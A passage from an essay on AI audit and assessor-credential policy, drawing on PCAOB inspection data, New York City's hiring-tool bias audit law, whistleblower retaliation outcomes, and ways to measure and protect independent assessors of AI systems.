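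The steep American improvement may not be entirely real. EY credits its results to a $1 billion investment in technology and staff. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Are the Big Four Auditors’ PCAOB Inspection Results Too Good* (2026) estimates that, on the earlier trend, the four largest firms would have had a rate of about 14% to 17% in 2025. It puts the odds that chance alone explains the fall from 20% to 8% at about 1 in 14,000. The SEC had also replaced all but one of the PCAOB's board members and cut the PCAOB's budget. The post calls a laxer regulator a speculative explanation, since the process is secret, but discipline also slowed. Cornerstone Research's *Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) Enforcement Activity* (2026) counted 28 audit-related actions in 2025 before the PCAOB's chair left in July and five afterwards.

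A falling deficiency rate can therefore mean better auditors or gentler inspectors. An AI scheme could tell which by having a second team, which doesn't answer to the first, reinspect some of the same audits. If it inspected only a few audits a year, it would also need to wait for more results before judging a trend. If 20% of AI audits were deficient and inspectors checked ten a year, they would find no deficiencies in about one year in nine (0.8¹⁰ ≈ 11%).

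### New York City's audits of hiring tools

New York City has required AI audits since July 2023, and the results have been poor. Local Law 144 covers employers that rely heavily on automated tools to decide whom to hire or promote. Each year they must have an independent auditor test the tool for racial and sex bias, and publish a summary of the audit.

The auditor compares how often the tool selects people from different groups. Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing the Audits*, give the example of a tool that advances 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women. The women's "impact ratio" is

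0.40 / 0.50 = 0.80.

US regulators generally treat a ratio below 0.80 as evidence of possible discrimination. But Local Law 144 sets no minimum, so an employer can keep using a tool whose ratio is far below 0.80.

For *Null Compliance* (2024), 155 student investigators looked for audit reports and notices to job applicants from 391 employers. They found reports from 18 (5%) and notices from 13 (3%). They couldn't tell how many of the others had broken the law. An employer decides for itself whether its tool influences decisions enough for the law to apply, so one with no audit might be breaking the law, might be exempt, or might not use such a tool. The study calls this uncertainty "null compliance".

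The auditors were frustrated too. For *Auditing Work*, Groves, Metcalf and colleagues (2024) interviewed 17 experts and practitioners between July 2023 and January 2024. Auditors struggled to get data from employers and from the vendors that built the tools, and people disagreed widely about who counted as a legitimate auditor. Nine interviewees described the 0.80 ratio as a flawed target that they had to address to satisfy clients. The study concluded that the law had failed to create an effective auditing regime. Some auditors declined to take part, and 17 interviews are too few to show how common each problem was.

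By November 2024, Gerchick and colleagues had found 116 published audits. The search took hundreds of hours because the city keeps no central collection. Some employers had replaced an old audit with a new one at the same web address, so the earlier results disappeared. Missing data was a worse problem. In the example above, suppose another 40 women applied without stating their sex and the tool rejected them all. The true selection rate for women would be 40 out of 140, or 29%, and the impact ratio would be 0.57 instead of 0.80. The published audit would still report 0.80. It might also include the number of applicants who hadn't stated their sex, but a reader couldn't tell how many were women.

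The state comptroller then checked how well the city enforced the law between July 2023 and June 2025. The city's consumer and worker protection agency had reviewed 32 companies' audits and found one problem. State auditors found at least 17 potential violations at the same companies, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). State auditors also phoned the city's helpline to make test complaints, and 75% of the calls never reached the agency.

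The agency replied that it saw no evidence of widespread violations and had limited resources. Timko and Schmidt's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* reports that the agency fully accepted 10 of the 13 recommendations and part of another. It declined to study why it received so few complaints or to look routinely for unreported violations. The agency now has more money, more staff and a more aggressive commissioner, according to WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026), so its enforcement of the bias audit law may improve.

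### How often retaliation claims succeed

An assessor considering refusing will want to know how others in her position have fared in court. The closest evidence comes from whistleblower cases.

The law professor Richard Moberly studied the first three years of retaliation claims under the Sarbanes-Oxley Act. OSHA, which investigates the claims first, found for the employee in 13 of the 361 cases it decided (3.6%). Employees who appealed to an administrative judge won 6 of 93 (6.5%). In his 2007 article, Moberly argued that officials had interpreted the law too strictly and sometimes applied it wrongly, so the low rates don't prove that most of the claims lacked merit.

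OSHA's later figures, which cover all the retaliation laws it enforces, are only a little more encouraging. From the 2010s into the early 2020s, it typically ruled for the employee in a few per cent of completed cases, while perhaps a fifth or a quarter ended in a settlement. Settlements range from good results for the employee to small payments to someone who can't afford to continue.

These rates make a refusal look more expensive than it did for the evaluator with $600,000 in unvested shares and a 30% chance of dismissal. If the law restored her shares in a more realistic 25% of dismissals, instead of 40%, her average cost would rise from $108,000 to

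0.30 × 0.75 × $600,000 = $135,000.

Even that assumes every settlement restores all her shares. A new refusal right with a more favorable burden of proof might improve her chances, but its designers should publish the success rate each year rather than assume it does.

### When nobody refuses

Suppose two developers each release 100 systems and each receive four refusals, all justified. At the first, five systems were unsafe and assessors objected to 80% of them. At the second, 40 were unsafe, but assessors were frightened and objected to only 10%. Despite the equal number of refusals, the first developer released one unsafe system without an objection and the second released 36.

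New York's agency had a similar problem when it treated a lack of evidence as reassuring while most test complaints were not reaching the right place. Besides surveying assessors about pressure, as Boeing did, a regulator can plant a serious fault in a system before release and see how assessors respond. If they find the fault and record it but still sign, they are probably afraid or indifferent. If they never find it, they need better training or more access.

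### Five measures and how to game them

A regulator could track the scheme with five measures. Once money or reputations depend on them, people will try to improve the numbers without improving the work.

| Measure | How to calculate it | How people could game it | A partial defence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planted-fault detection | Share of secretly planted faults that assessors find | Learn the usual faults, or report everything as suspicious | Change the faults often and publish the rate of false alarms |
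| Disagreement between repeat audits | Share of important findings on which two separate teams differ | Copy the first team's report, or write findings too vague to contradict | Keep the first report from the second team and require specific findings |
| Refusals upheld | Share of refusals that an independent reviewer supports | Refuse only in obvious cases, or appoint friendly reviewers | Publish the total number and have outsiders recheck some decisions |
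| Careers after two years | Refusers' pay and jobs compared with those of similar colleagues | Keep a refuser in an empty job until the two years are up | Ask about duties as well as pay, and check some cases again later |
| Clients lost after adverse reports | Rate of client losses after adverse reports, minus the rate after favourable ones | Keep the auditor but cut her hours, or soften the reports | Record changes in fees and scope, and inspect the drafts |

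Planted-fault detection is the most direct measure, but it needs many faults. If assessors find 15 of 20, their true detection rate could plausibly be from 51% to 91%. If they find 75 of 100, the range narrows to about 65% to 83%. Inspectors also have to remove the planted faults before release, so someone at the developer must know about them without telling the assessors.

Two teams can agree because both are right or because both have the same blind spot. This is a particular danger when they use similar AI tools. If ρ is the correlation between the tools' errors, Ghanem and Al-Bander calculate that n AI auditors are worth only

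n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent ones. With a correlation of 0.44, nine auditors are worth about two. The second team should therefore use a different model, or test important findings by hand.

A regulator shouldn't aim for the highest possible share of refusals upheld. If reviewers uphold every refusal, assessors are probably staying silent whenever they have any doubt. Upholding 30% of refusals might be healthy if the reviews are quick and the refusals concern serious dangers.

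The two measures of what happens to people and firms will involve small numbers for years. If only six assessors refuse in a year, even an anonymous table could reveal who they are, so the regulator should combine several years of data before publishing. It should also interview the assessors who refused, because one whose pay has kept up may still have lost her projects, and a settlement may forbid her to tell anyone but the regulator.

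Before the scheme starts, the government should decide which results would lead it to change or abandon the credential. The most important comparison is between certified and uncertified assessors who get the same access, time and tools. If uncertified assessors find 60% of planted faults and certified ones find 75%, a trial would need about 150 attempts by each group to have a good chance of detecting the difference, and more if each person makes several attempts. A trial that size is affordable, and if it found no worthwhile difference, the government would have little reason to keep requiring the credential.
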